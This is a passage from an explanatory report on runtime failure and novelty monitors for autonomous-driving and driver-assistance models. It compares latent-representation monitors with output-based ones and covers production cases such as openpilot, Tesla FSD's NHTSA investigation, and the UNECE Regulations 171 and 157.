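| Planning representation | 0.844 | 0.712 |
| Ego state, planned path and command | 0.900 | 0.839 |
| All of these and the planning representation | 0.890 | 0.823 |

The novelty scores were no better than guessing, or barely better, although the researchers report none for the planning representation itself. The trained latent monitor did well. It beat both the ego state and the planned path when each was used with only the command, so a comparison with either of those alone would have suggested that internal access helps. But the ego state and path together did better than the latent monitor, probably because each makes the other more informative. For example, a path that covers 20 metres in three seconds is ordinary for a car travelling at 7 metres per second but means hard braking at 15.

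Each gate withheld the fifth of frames with the highest scores, or roughly 1,024 frames. This lowered the failure rate among the remaining frames from 31.4 per cent to 20.0 per cent for the latent gate, which used the planning representation, 17.1 per cent for the gate without internal access, which used the 24 numbers, and 17.6 per cent for the combined gate, which used both. About 790 of the frames withheld by the latent gate were failures, compared with 910 for the gate without internal access and 885 for the combined gate. Even a perfect gate would have left a failure rate of 14.2 per cent, because there were more failures than withheld frames.

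### Predicting failure and adding information

A latent monitor can predict failure well and still add nothing to a monitor without internal access, if it catches only failures the other already catches. Suppose a monitor of the car's motion and path catches 60 of 100 failures. One latent monitor catches 50, all among those 60, and another catches 20, all among the other 40. If neither causes extra false alarms, the first adds nothing and the second raises the total to 80, even though the first is much better on its own.

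Advani and colleagues therefore recommend adding the latent representation to the best monitor that lacks it and measuring the change on the same cases. When failure meant only a mean path error above 2 metres, the latent monitor reached an AUROC of 0.868, the monitor without internal access 0.924, and the combined monitor 0.917. By this standard, RiskMonitor's high AUROC shows that a planner's internal tokens help predict collisions, but not that a gate would perform worse without them.

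They found the same pattern in the lane-mapping network LaneSegNet. They counted a frame as a failure if its predicted lanes were more than 0.5 metres from the true ones on average. This label covers only predicted lanes that they could match to real ones, so it ignores missed and invented lanes.

Novelty did help predict error in this task. The bird's-eye-view features gave the AUROC of 0.73 mentioned earlier, and the camera features reached 0.679. The 16 per cent of frames that the bird's-eye-view score flagged had a mean error of 0.66 metres, compared with 0.47 for the rest. The contrast with VAD may be partly due to how the researchers condensed the features. They kept the four quarters of LaneSegNet's bird's-eye view separate but averaged VAD's over the whole scene, which removes most information about where things are.

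The best trained latent monitor of LaneSegNet scored 0.780. An output monitor using 167 measurements of the predicted lanes, such as length, curvature and overlap, scored 0.825. Duplicate lanes, for example, may indicate an error and can be detected from the output alone. Adding the latent features to the output measurements lowered the score to 0.811.

The researchers recomputed that difference on 2,000 resamples of the test recordings, which gave a 95 per cent interval from −0.035 to +0.008. Averaged over five training runs, the difference was +0.006, with an interval from −0.016 to +0.027, so a small gain remains possible. They also trained a model to combine the two monitors' scores. With a fifth of the frames withheld, this lowered the failure rate among the rest only from 32.86 to 32.78 per cent.

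### When the label depends on the planned path

The comparison on VAD may be unfair to the latent monitor. Path error is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, and the monitor without internal access receives the planned path as input, so it only has to predict the human's. The ego state helps with this. Advani and colleagues cite earlier work in which a planner that used only the car's own motion performed competitively on nuScenes. Also, most of the error is in speed or timing. Three seconds ahead, 79 per cent of planned positions were more than 1 metre off along the direction of travel, and 32 per cent were that far off sideways. The monitor without internal access may therefore work as a second, simpler planner that flags disagreement with the first, and it could score well without any information about the surrounding traffic.

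In reply, Advani and colleagues point to two kinds of failure that depend on scene geometry the monitor never receives. In the first, which occurred in 12.8 per cent of frames, the planned path brings the car within 1 metre of the actual position of a vehicle or pedestrian. In the second, which occurred in 15.3 per cent, the car's outline touches the edge of the road where the human driver's path did not.

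| Failure | AUROC: latent | AUROC: ego state, path and command | AUROC: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean path error above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Sideways error above 1 m | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not listed |
| Contact with the road edge | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The road-edge result is good evidence against the objection. VAD's planning representation combines information about the car and the map, so it should have an advantage here, yet it did worse than the 24 numbers, and adding it to them brought no clear gain.

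The result for nearby road users is less decisive. Two monitors with such different inputs could reach the same AUROC by catching different failures, and combining them would then help. The paper says that adding the latent representation brought no clear gain here either, but gives no score for the combination. The definition of failure also ignores how close the human driver came to other road users, so ordinary driving in a narrow street could count as a failure.

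A monitor can also score well on the heading label just by recognizing turns. The driving command alone predicted large heading errors with an AUROC of 0.795, because these errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On strongly curved paths, no monitor did much better than guessing. The label for contact with the road edge may have the same problem, since a path is more likely to touch the edge in a bend.

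The audit covers only two models and uses simple monitors. These may have missed useful information, since RiskMonitor's token-only version did better on a similar but rarer kind of near-collision. Advani and colleagues also tried a model that, like RiskMonitor, weighs road users individually, but it reached only 0.697. The tests were open-loop, so no planned path led to a real or simulated crash.

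A bigger gap for a novelty gate is that the training and test frames came from the same collections of recordings. A monitor of speed and path may work well on these frames because it has learned how people drive where they were recorded. In snow or with a new camera, what it learned could cause errors and the latent representation might be more useful, but the audit did not test this.

### A closed-loop result in favour of internal access

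In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran three planners, VAD, UniAD and DriveTransformer, on 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, and these drives did include crashes. They trained a monitor to predict whether the car would collide, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route within two seconds.

The monitor gives a risk score ℓ_n to each internal vector, whether it describes a road user, the car's own plan or a piece of the map, and pools the N scores as

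g = τ log((1/N) Σ_n exp(ℓ_n/τ)).

If one road user scores 5 and nine others score 0, the plain average is 0.5, but this formula gives about 2.8 when τ is 1. A single dangerous vehicle therefore still stands out in heavy traffic. Averaging over the whole scene, as the audit did for some of VAD's features, can hide it.

On DriveTransformer, the latent monitor reached an AUROC of 0.833. Liang and colleagues compare it most closely with a score that measures how abruptly recent plans and controls change. That score reached 0.715. At a threshold that flagged at most 5 per cent of safe frames, however, the two warned of about the same share of failures, 49.7 and 50.5 per cent. The latent monitor's average warning time was 0.07 seconds longer, counting missed failures as zero.

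The other two baselines estimate how changes in the surrounding traffic would affect the plan. None of the three baselines is a monitor trained on ego state, command and planned path, the combination that did best in the audit. The result therefore shows that a monitor with internal access can outperform some output-based scores in closed-loop driving, but it does not show that internal access would improve a strong output-based score.

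### TriDrive's warning probe

A test of driver warnings suggests the opposite. *Joint Driver, Vehicle, and Road Modeling for Forecasting and Driver Monitoring* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents TriDrive, which forecasts what the driver, the car and the road ahead will do over the next five seconds. A separate probe determines when to warn the driver. The researchers trained one version of the probe on 641 numbers, nearly all from the forecasting model's latent states, and another on 77 current measurements, such as the gap to the vehicle ahead and how long the driver has been looking away.

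A test on 512 moments compared a probe on the forecasting model's latent representation with a probe on current measurements. Human annotators had judged a warning justified in 63 of those moments. The latent probe reached an AUROC of 0.589, or 0.614 with another version of the forecasting model, while the measurement probe reached 0.712. The measurement probe's lead over the first latent probe appeared in all three training runs, but its lead over the second was clear in only one. At thresholds set on separate data, the latent probes warned 1.3 to 1.9 times as often as the measurement probe.

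Wang and colleagues caution that the latent states were learned by training on forecasts, not warnings. The latent probe was a network with about 41,000 parameters, trained on only 979 labels. The other probe used decision trees, so the two differed in learning method as well as in the information they received. The experiment also did not combine the latent states with the current measurements, so it does not show whether the latent states would add anything to those measurements.

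The test provides only limited evidence about a forecasting gate, because its target was the annotators' judgements. These seem to have depended mainly on the present, whereas a gate has to predict errors about the future. When the researchers gave the probe on current measurements the true future instead of a forecast, its AUROC rose only from 0.712 to 0.731, a difference that could be chance. Learned features can also work for this task. Those of VideoMAEv2, a general video network, reached 0.781, although the test was too small to establish that they were better than the current measurements.

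### REDOUBT: latent novelty with output uncertainty

Internal access did help when the aim was to recognize unfamiliar conditions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *REDOUBT*, attached a novelty score to four path planners and tested it on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives with a simulator. The score uses flow matching, which trains a network u to move random starting points gradually until they are distributed like the training representations. To score a representation z₁, the system runs the movement backwards to its starting point z₀ and calculates

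log p₁(z₁) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ ∇·u_t(z_t) dt.

As with a normalizing flow, the second term corrects for stretching and squeezing. REDOUBT then combines this with E_p, a measure of the planner's confidence in its candidate paths:

E = λ log p₁(z₁) + (1 − λ) E_p.

A low E means that the scenario is unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues trained the planners on the more common half of nuPlan's scenario types, which make up 95 per cent of the data, and treated the rest as unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC for recognizing unfamiliar scenarios, averaged over the planners. The first row is the paper's baseline, a similar confidence score.

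| Score | Open loop | Closed loop, other traffic does not react | Closed loop, other traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's confidence | 0.705 | 0.685 | 0.653 |
| Latent novelty | 0.832 | 0.785 | 0.808 |
| Both | 0.852 | 0.830 | 0.821 |

The latent score clearly improved on the planner's confidence, but confidence is a weak baseline, as the ego state alone was for VAD. nuPlan defines its scenario types by driving attributes, so a monitor trained on the car's motion, the planned path and the map might also detect many of the rare types.

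These results also measure how well the gate detects unfamiliar scenarios rather than planner failures. In the combined test, an unfamiliar scenario counts as unsafe even if the planner handles it without a violation. REDOUBT flagged 90.5 per cent of the unsafe scenarios, but only 1.2 of those percentage points came from familiar scenarios with a violation. The paper gives no false-alarm rate with the 90.5 per cent figure, which a gate could raise to 100 per cent by rejecting every scenario.

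A separate part of REDOUBT predicts violations directly. When other traffic reacted, its AUROC was 0.757 for collisions that were the planner's fault and 0.795 for leaving the road, compared with 0.657 and 0.671 for the confidence score. Predicting violations is closer to the purpose of a gate, but the comparison again doesn't include a trained monitor without internal access.

### An experiment that would decide

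The audit used a strong baseline without changing the conditions, while REDOUBT changed the conditions but used a weak baseline. A decisive experiment would do both in closed-loop driving:

1. Freeze a planner and run it on pairs of simulated routes that differ in one respect, such as fog or an unfamiliar object. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, cites Fail2Drive, which found that strong driving models can degrade sharply in such paired tests.
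2. Record collisions and departures from the road, and train three monitors on them: one with ego state, command and planned path, one with the latent representation, and one with both. Train each with several kinds of network, so that a weak probe doesn't decide the result.
3. Add novelty scores to the first and third monitors. Some should score the latent representation together with the planned action, because Seo and colleagues found that a density score did poorly without the action.
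4. Keep whole kinds of change out of training and tuning, fix the thresholds, and compare the monitors on the same routes, with turns and straight roads scored separately.
5. Let each gate trigger the same fallback, and count the crashes it prevents and the unnecessary interventions it causes.

Suppose that, out of every 100 failures, a monitor with the latent representation catches 8 that the first monitor missed and misses 3 that the first monitor caught. The experiment would need about 340 independent failures to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gain. The closed-loop study of VAD, UniAD and DriveTransformer had 44 test routes and counted at most one failure per route when measuring the share of failures that triggered a warning.

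If the latent representation helped only on the changed routes, a carmaker would have reason to use it for a novelty score and leave ordinary failures to a monitor that checks motion and path. If it also helped on familiar routes, that would suggest the audit missed something because its monitors were simple or its data were open-loop. If it helped on neither, the carmaker could do without access to the latent representation for the failures and changes in the test.

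## Detection of unfamiliar conditions in driver-assistance systems on the road

No public documentation appears to describe a production car that scores its forecasting model's latent representation to decide whether to use a forecast. Carmakers may have such gates without publishing them. The checks they describe cover the road, the car's speed, the sensors and the driver.

### Checks that makers document

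Driver-assistance systems check the road and speed to keep the car inside its operational design domain. General Motors lets drivers use its hands-free system, Super Cruise, only on roads it has mapped. According to Tesla's *Lane Assist*, a page from the Model Y manual, the car displays coloured lines showing how close nearby objects are between about 12 and 140 km/h, and at lower speeds only when the automatic steering is on. Such limits are easy to test, but a car within them can still meet conditions that its training data barely cover.

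In *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, Tesla writes that the function works best on roads that Tesla vehicles often use. The manual page mentions no score for how familiar a road is, although the function uses GPS data as well as the forward cameras. Instead, on every road, the function displays a notice and then slows the car for each traffic light it detects, including green ones.

A car can also detect errors by comparing its sensors' readings. If the camera reading places the vehicle ahead 60 metres away and the radar reading places it 35 metres away, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the training data contained. A car that relies on cameras alone cannot make this comparison.

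| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Map and road type | A road outside the design domain | Roadworks newer than the map |
| Speed | A speed the maker did not allow for | Anything strange at a permitted speed |
| Condition of the camera | Dirt, glare or fog | A clear image of an unfamiliar scene |
| Sensor disagreement | A fault in one sensor | An error that both sensors share |
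| Driver attention | A distracted or sleepy driver | Any fault in the forecast |
| Learned confidence | Cases in which the model expects an error | Confident errors |
| Novelty score on the latent representation | Representations unlike those from training | Errors on ordinary inputs |

Learned confidence is one of the model's outputs and depends on what the model learned to predict. It is easily confused with a novelty score because both come from a network.

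### openpilot

Owners install openpilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai, in their own cars. Its code is public, so outsiders can inspect it. In *Safety*, comma.ai describes openpilot as adaptive cruise control combined with automated lane centring, and requires the driver to pay attention at all times.

*comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026), an independent study of the code, explains how the driving model works. A vision network turns the images from a narrow and a wide camera into 1,024 numbers. A second network, the policy, reads two seconds of these features, at five sets a second, and outputs the curvature and acceleration the car should follow. In training, it learns five alternative paths and an uncertainty b for each predicted value, using the loss

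|y − μ|/b + log 2b,

where μ is the prediction and y the true value. For a given set of similar cases, the loss is lowest when b equals their average error, so b works as a built-in failure score. It has the usual weakness that the network learned it from its training data.

The 1,024 numbers would be a natural input for a novelty score, but comma.ai documents no such score, and adding one would be difficult. In *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai announced a driving model that it had trained entirely in a learned simulator, so developers would have to decide whether "familiar" means similar to real recordings or to the generated video on which the policy learned to drive. During training, comma.ai also adds noise that limits the features to about 700 bits of information, so that the policy cannot exploit flaws in the simulator. The noise may remove details that make a scene unusual, much as feature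 collapse does.

openpilot does have a learned confidence measure. In the public code of 2025, the driving model estimates the chance that the driver will brake, press the accelerator or override the steering within the next 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds. The code combines the three probabilities as

p = 1 − (1 − p_brake)(1 − p_accelerator)(1 − p_steering).

With probabilities of 2, 1 and 3 per cent, p is about 5.9 per cent. The code then calculates the probability for each two-second interval, averages five successive predictions for the same interval, and converts the average into a green, yellow or red confidence class.

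This failure score uses human interventions as labels. The score is imperfect because drivers also intervene to let somebody merge or to take an exit. The confidence class does not change the steering or braking. On comma.ai's comma four device, a ball on the screen shows the driver how confident the model is.

Two related outputs do affect the car. In openpilot's standard mode, the model's predictions of accelerator and brake use can limit unnatural acceleration. The model also estimates the car's motion and the uncertainty of that estimate. If the uncertainty jumps while the car is moving, the 2025 code treats this as a sign that the model is interpreting the scene poorly. openpilot then tells the driver to take control immediately and disengages after about three seconds. This is a complete gate, with a learned score, a threshold and a fallback, but its score comes from an output instead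 of the latent representation. A steady error, such as BADAS-3.0's on the Waymo camera, might not trigger it.

Another layer of protection is a separate microcontroller between openpilot and the car, which blocks commands that exceed fixed limits. It limits the damage from a bad forecast without evaluating the forecast. Even at the strongest steering it permits, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. The driver can take back control at any time by braking, and the microcontroller stops sending commands if the openpilot software crashes. The idea is that doing nothing is always safe in a Level 2 system. In a bend, this holds only if the driver is ready to steer, so a third camera monitors the driver's face, eyes and gaze. comma.ai calls driver alertness "necessary, but not sufficient" for safe use.

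### BADAS in dashcams and remotely driven cars

Nexar, a company that collects dashcam video, makes the BADAS collision models. BADAS-1.0 took 2.5 seconds to process each clip, too slow to run in a car, so Nexar used it on recorded drives. Goldshmidt and colleagues designed two smaller versions of BADAS-2.0 to run on in-car devices. On a Jetson Thor, an embedded computer from NVIDIA, these take 12.5 and 5.9 milliseconds per clip, well within the 125 milliseconds between frames.

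TechTime's *Vay to Integrate Nexar’s AI Accident Prediction Model* reports that Vay plans to use Nexar's model, BADAS, in its remotely driven cars. In Vay's commercial service in Las Vegas, an operator in a control centre drives an empty car to a customer, who then drives it to the destination, where the operator takes over again. BADAS would analyse video from the car and alert the operator to dangers such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

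Goldshmidt and colleagues describe no abstention or novelty score for BADAS-2.0, and TechTime mentions none for Vay. Vay's cameras may differ from the dashcams in Nexar's training data, and a change of camera distorted BADAS-3.0's speed estimates. The effect on collision warnings could be smaller, and Nexar may adapt the model to Vay's cars. In remote driving, mud on a lens affects the operator's view as well as the model's input, so the operator can't compensate as well as a driver who sees the road directly.

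The operator may also have less warning than the announcement suggests. Nexar says that its model predicted accidents 4.9 seconds ahead on average, and Goldshmidt and colleagues report the same figure for BADAS-Open, a public version trained on 1,500 videos, in a test on Nexar recordings. However, a model can get a long average warning time by raising the alarm early in almost every clip. An older method called DSTA averaged 9.8 seconds of warning on the same recordings, although its AUROC was 0.54, close to guessing. When Goldshmidt and colleagues tested BADAS-2.0 on rare scenes with a fixed alarm threshold, it warned 1.31 seconds ahead on average in the events it detected. These figures are not directly comparable because the tests used different clips and models, but a remote operator has to respond in the time left after the video arrives.

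### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The most detailed official record of how a production system detects poor visibility comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" to recognize when visibility is too poor for the cameras. This system is in effect a gate that falls back to alerting the driver.

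NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. It closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes of this kind. In each of those, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

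If glare keeps the system from detecting a vehicle, a gate that scores only detected road users would have no vehicle to assess. RiskMonitor had the same weakness when used with the UniAD planner. A check on the image itself could still detect the glare.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had received it.

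The system's miss rate cannbe calculated because the record includes nine crashes but no count of correct warnings or hours driven in poor visibility. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA still calls the defect "alleged" and has not concluded that better detection would have prevented the crashes.

In a second document with the same title, NHTSA opened the next stage, an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and began to examine six more incidents. On 2 July 2026, it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a list of 24 requests that cover nearly every part of a gate.

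| Part of the gate | What NHTSA asked Tesla to provide |
|---|---|
| Score | How the system recognizes poor visibility, and how many training and test examples contain fog, glare or dust |
| Threshold | The cut-off values, and when and why Tesla changed them |
| Errors | Counts of correct detections, misses, false alarms and correct rejections |
| Delay | The time from the first sign of an obstruction to its detection, the alert and the handover |
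| Fallback | The form of each alert, and any braking or steering before the handover |

The letter names two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". NHTSA asked for the training data and classification thresholds of both, which suggests they are trained classifiers. It is unclear from the letter whether they use camera images, the driving model's latent representation or something else. If Tesla trained them on labelled fog, glare and dust, they resemble the gates trained on added outliers and may likewise miss conditions that nobody labelled.

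NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had adjusted the thresholds after introducing "direct photon-counting". Tesla claimed in April 2025 that this new way of processing camera data eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Even if it improves the images, it changes the classifier's input. A threshold set for the old images could then reject a different share of the new ones, so Tesla would need to recalibrate it.

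Other requests in NHTSA's letter concern the balance between missed detections and unnecessary interruptions. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, so a driver has to look at the screen to notice it. Tesla may have wanted to spare drivers from false alarms, but the letter does not give its reasons. NHTSA asked for those reasons and any studies of the effect on drivers. It also asked about changes since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking, and whether these had increased missed detections.

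NHTSA infers from the circumstances of the nine crashes that drivers may not have known that FSD could no longer detect hazards properly, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asked Tesla to explain a series of public statements, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to watch for conditions that the detection system might miss.

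Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026, and no finding from the engineering analysis has become public. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a later crash, on 13 October, in which a Tesla drove into a closed section of a Californian freeway and hit a parked police car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or established that poor visibility played a part.

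### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed at motorway roadworks in Anhui province, China, killing three people. According to the timeline Xiaomi published three days later, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with its motorway assistant engaged. Barriers had closed the carriageway ahead and diverted traffic to the other side.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle and begins to slow |
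| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers and brakes |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits a concrete barrier, after a last confirmed speed of about 97 km/h |

The warning came 2 to 4 seconds before the impact, less than the 5 to 15 seconds researchers recommend for takeover requests. The driver responded within about a second, which suggests the warning came too late for even a quick reaction to prevent the crash.

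Xiaomi also stated that the automatic emergency braking in this version of the car did not respond to cones, water-filled barriers, stones or animals. This design limit would apply even in familiar scenes. The timeline does not show when the cameras could first have detected the barriers or how the model represented them, so it gives no basis for blaming the crash on a missing novelty gate.

### Waymo's recalls

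DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a column on why world models struggle with roadworks, describes two recalls of Waymo's robotaxis, which have no driver to warn. In May 2026, Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars because some could not avoid flooded stretches of road. In late June, it recalled 3,871 because some might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at high speed.

The June recall covers two faults. A car might fail to recognize the closed zone, or it might enter the zone because it prioritized avoiding another hazard. A novelty score could help with the first fault if the cones or signs looked unusual. It would probably not help with the second, because the car may have perceived a familiar scene correctly and then weighed the risks badly. DoNews argues that floods and roadworks are common enough to have been in Waymo's training. If so, unfamiliarity may not have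 been the main problem in either recall.

Unnecessary braking is also dangerous. Cruise, another robotaxi company, recalled nearly 1,200 cars because they braked hard when they did not need to, in some cases causing collisions and injuries. A gate that triggers hard braking whenever a scene looks unfamiliar could have the same effect. Zoox recalled 270 robotaxis in 2025 after its system misjudged the path of another vehicle. This was a forecasting error, but the column does not give enough detail to tell whether the situation was unusual or the model was wrong about an ordinary one.

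### Silent trials

Developers can test a gate on the road in a silent trial, often called shadow mode. The gate runs in customers' cars and the software logs its decisions, but the car drives and warns as if the gate were absent. Developers can then measure false alarms in real traffic before any driver hears one. A large fleet also quickly accumulates the hundreds of hours of driving needed to measure rare false alarms.

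Measuring misses is harder because developers must review forecasts the gate accepted. Suppose 1,000 of the million forecasts in a trial fail. The gate would have withheld 5,000 forecasts, including 600 of the failures. If the cars upload only those 5,000 cases, reviewers can find that 12 per cent of the rejections were correct, but they learn nothing about the other 400 failures. A random sample of 10,000 accepted forecasts would contain about four of them. From four cases, developers could conclude only that the gate catches between about 37 and 85 per cent of failures.

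The sample also has to include the data the gate needs. openpilot divides drives into one-minute segments and, by default, uploads only a reduced log and low-resolution video, though owners can choose to share full recordings. If a gate needs full camera images, developers must therefore run it on the device or rely on owners who share their recordings, and those owners' roads and habits may not be typical. openpilot's developers can also replay stored logs through new software to compare several gates on the same drives.

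Like open-loop tests, silent trials cannot measure how drivers and other road users would respond to the gate. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked for the number of visibility alerts before each crash that the driver could not see. If FSD logs such alerts, they could help investigators tell whether the system failed to detect the problem or detected it but did not warn the driver.

### Choosing clips for retraining

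The same logs can supply new training data. To build the training set for BADAS-2.0, Nexar ran BADAS-1.0 over millions of unlabelled drives and sent the clips with the highest risk scores to human reviewers. The reviewers confirmed or rejected each warning, and Nexar kept the confident false alarms as examples of safe driving that looks dangerous.

Between the two versions, the training set grew from 20,000 to 24,100 positive examples and from 20,000 to 119,500 negative examples. The false-positive rate on a test of 1,344 Nexar clips fell from 10.9 to 4.6 per cent. The added negatives are a plausible cause, though changes to the model and its training may also have contributed.

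Selecting clips by risk score leaves out the model's worst misses, because any real collision that BADAS-1.0 scored low never reached the reviewers this way. Nexar therefore also searched its recordings by weather, road type, time of day and objects. A novelty score would be a third way to find clips, since it can select an unusual clip whatever its risk score. But it would also select clips that show dirty lenses or ordinary hedges, which take up reviewers' time without necessarily improving the forecasts.

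The results for rare scenes suggest that unfamiliar conditions are a poor predictor of where a model fails. The table gives the percentage of events that each model flagged in advance.

| Scenes | BADAS-1.0 | BADAS-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 66.1% | 78.9% |
| Infrastructure | 68.8% | 90.6% |
| Rain | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Snow | 92.0% | 100% |
| Fog | 100% | 100% |

Goldshmidt and colleagues list both animal crossings and bad weather among the gaps in BADAS-1.0's training data. The model missed a third of the events with animals but flagged every event in fog, so more fog clips in training could not have raised its detection rate there. The comparison is rough because the test has only 888 clips across ten groups. BADAS-1.0 also helped to find clips for the test, so the test probably favours the kinds of events the model already recognized.

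Retraining a driving model on selected failures can create new ones. DoNews cites work by Feng Shuo of Tsinghua University and researchers at the University of Michigan on a "seesaw effect", in which training makes a model safer in some situations and less safe in others. To address this, they choose failures that are useful for training instead of collecting as many as possible. World Engine, a system from a group at the University of Hong Kong with Huawei and Tsinghua, rebuilds dangerous moments from driving logs as interactive simulations. It then varies the traffic so that developers can test whether the model has learned to handle that kind of danger or only the recorded case.

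Retraining the encoder changes its latent representation. If the car has a novelty gate, the developers then have to refit the gate's score to the new representation and recalibrate its threshold.

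## What standards and regulators require

In the European Union and many other countries, a carmaker needs government approval before it can sell a car with a driver-assistance system. Many of the rules come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and two of its regulations set out what a system must do at the limits of its operational design domain (ODD). Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, and Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on a motorway until it asks the driver to take over.

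### Driver assistance at its limits

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires the maker of a driver-assistance system to declare the system's limits, called "system boundaries", taking into account conditions such as fog, darkness, road surface and roadworks. When the system detects that it has crossed a boundary, it must switch to stand-by, notify the driver immediately and end its assistance in a way the driver can control. When it detects that a boundary is approaching, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time", but the regulation doesn't specify how many seconds that is.

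The duty to detect a boundary is weaker than the duty to respond to one. The regulation uses "shall" for requirements that a system must always meet and "shall aim to" for those it may not always achieve, such as detecting its boundaries. If a system cannot detect a boundary, the maker must document this and convince the approval authority that the system is still safe. The rule for sensor failures is stricter, because a system "shall" be able to detect a blocked or misaligned sensor. A novelty score might not distinguish mud on the lens, which falls under the stricter rule, from fog, which falls under the weaker one.

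Two other provisions affect gate design. Makers must prevent rapid switching between active and stand-by modes, which hysteresis would help to do. A lane-keeping system must avoid a sudden loss of steering support at a boundary. This provision is meant to prevent the kind of behaviour Li and colleagues found in the two Level 2 cars they tested in China, which switched off lane keeping at the moment they warned the driver.

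Many unfamiliar scenes, such as an overturned lorry in clear weather, lie inside the declared boundaries. The boundary rules do not cover these scenes, but the authority's audit does. The manufacturer must analyse how a system with no fault could still create a danger by misinterpreting its surroundings. It must also show that the car remains safely controlled in untested conditions inside the boundaries.

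A car passes a basic scenario on the test track if it succeeds in two runs, and it may repeat one failed run. A system that succeeds in only 22 per cent of attempts would still pass two runs in a row about 5 per cent of the time. Approval therefore also relies heavily on the maker's own evidence, which must show success in at least 90 per cent of the corresponding tests.

### Takeover requests and the stop that follows

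UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* has to allow for a driver who is not watching the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, an entry in a database of vehicle rules, the original version took effect on 22 January 2021 and applied at speeds up to 60 km/h. A revision that took effect on 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

When the system reaches a limit, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, and keeps driving. It must switch off any on-board display the driver is using for other activities and intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, it performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing the car to a standstill with a target deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared. The manoeuvre may not begin until at least 10 seconds after the demand, except after a severe failure. The demand must come early enough for the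 car to stop before reaching a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, or as soon as the system detects an unexpected one.

| | Regulation 171 | Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is driving | The driver, with assistance | The system, until the driver takes over |
| At a detected limit | Notify the driver and end assistance | Request a takeover and keep driving |
| Time for the driver | No fixed minimum | Normally at least 10 seconds before the manoeuvre begins |
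| If the driver does not respond | Stop once the system judges the driver unavailable | Minimum risk manoeuvre to a standstill |

Regulation 171 requires the system to begin a safe stop if the driver remains disengaged. When the driver looks away, the system must warn within 5 seconds, intensify the warning within another 3, and begin the stop within another 10, for a maximum of 18 seconds. The maximum is 30 seconds for a driver who watches the road but has let go of the wheel. These limits apply only to disengaged drivers. In fog, an attentive driver can lose the system's help much sooner, as long as the change remains controllable.

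Under Regulation 157, the main difficulty is controlling the car while it waits for the driver to respond to a demand to take over. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared. It therefore has to stay in its lane and avoid other traffic for about 19 seconds after the demand. If a gate has withheld the forecast, the fallback has to do this without it. The exception for severe failures does not obviously apply, since an unfamiliar scene is not a fault in the car.

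### What is in force and what is not

The provisions of Regulation 171 described above are from the original version, in force since 22 September 2024. In 2025, the United Nations notified the countries that apply the regulation of amendments to it (United Nations, 2025). Further changes were under review in spring 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an April proposal that would clarify how systems detect boundaries and how testers should treat the repeatability of algorithms that do not follow fixed rules, which would include neural networks.

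UNECE's vehicle forum approved rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes this as adoption, but the rules have not yet been legally adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, Regulation 185, on 30 July 2026. The regulation will be adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

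The draft relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). One annex lists animal behaviours in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviours. The list could help developers choose what to test, since animals were the hardest group of rare scenes for the BADAS collision models.

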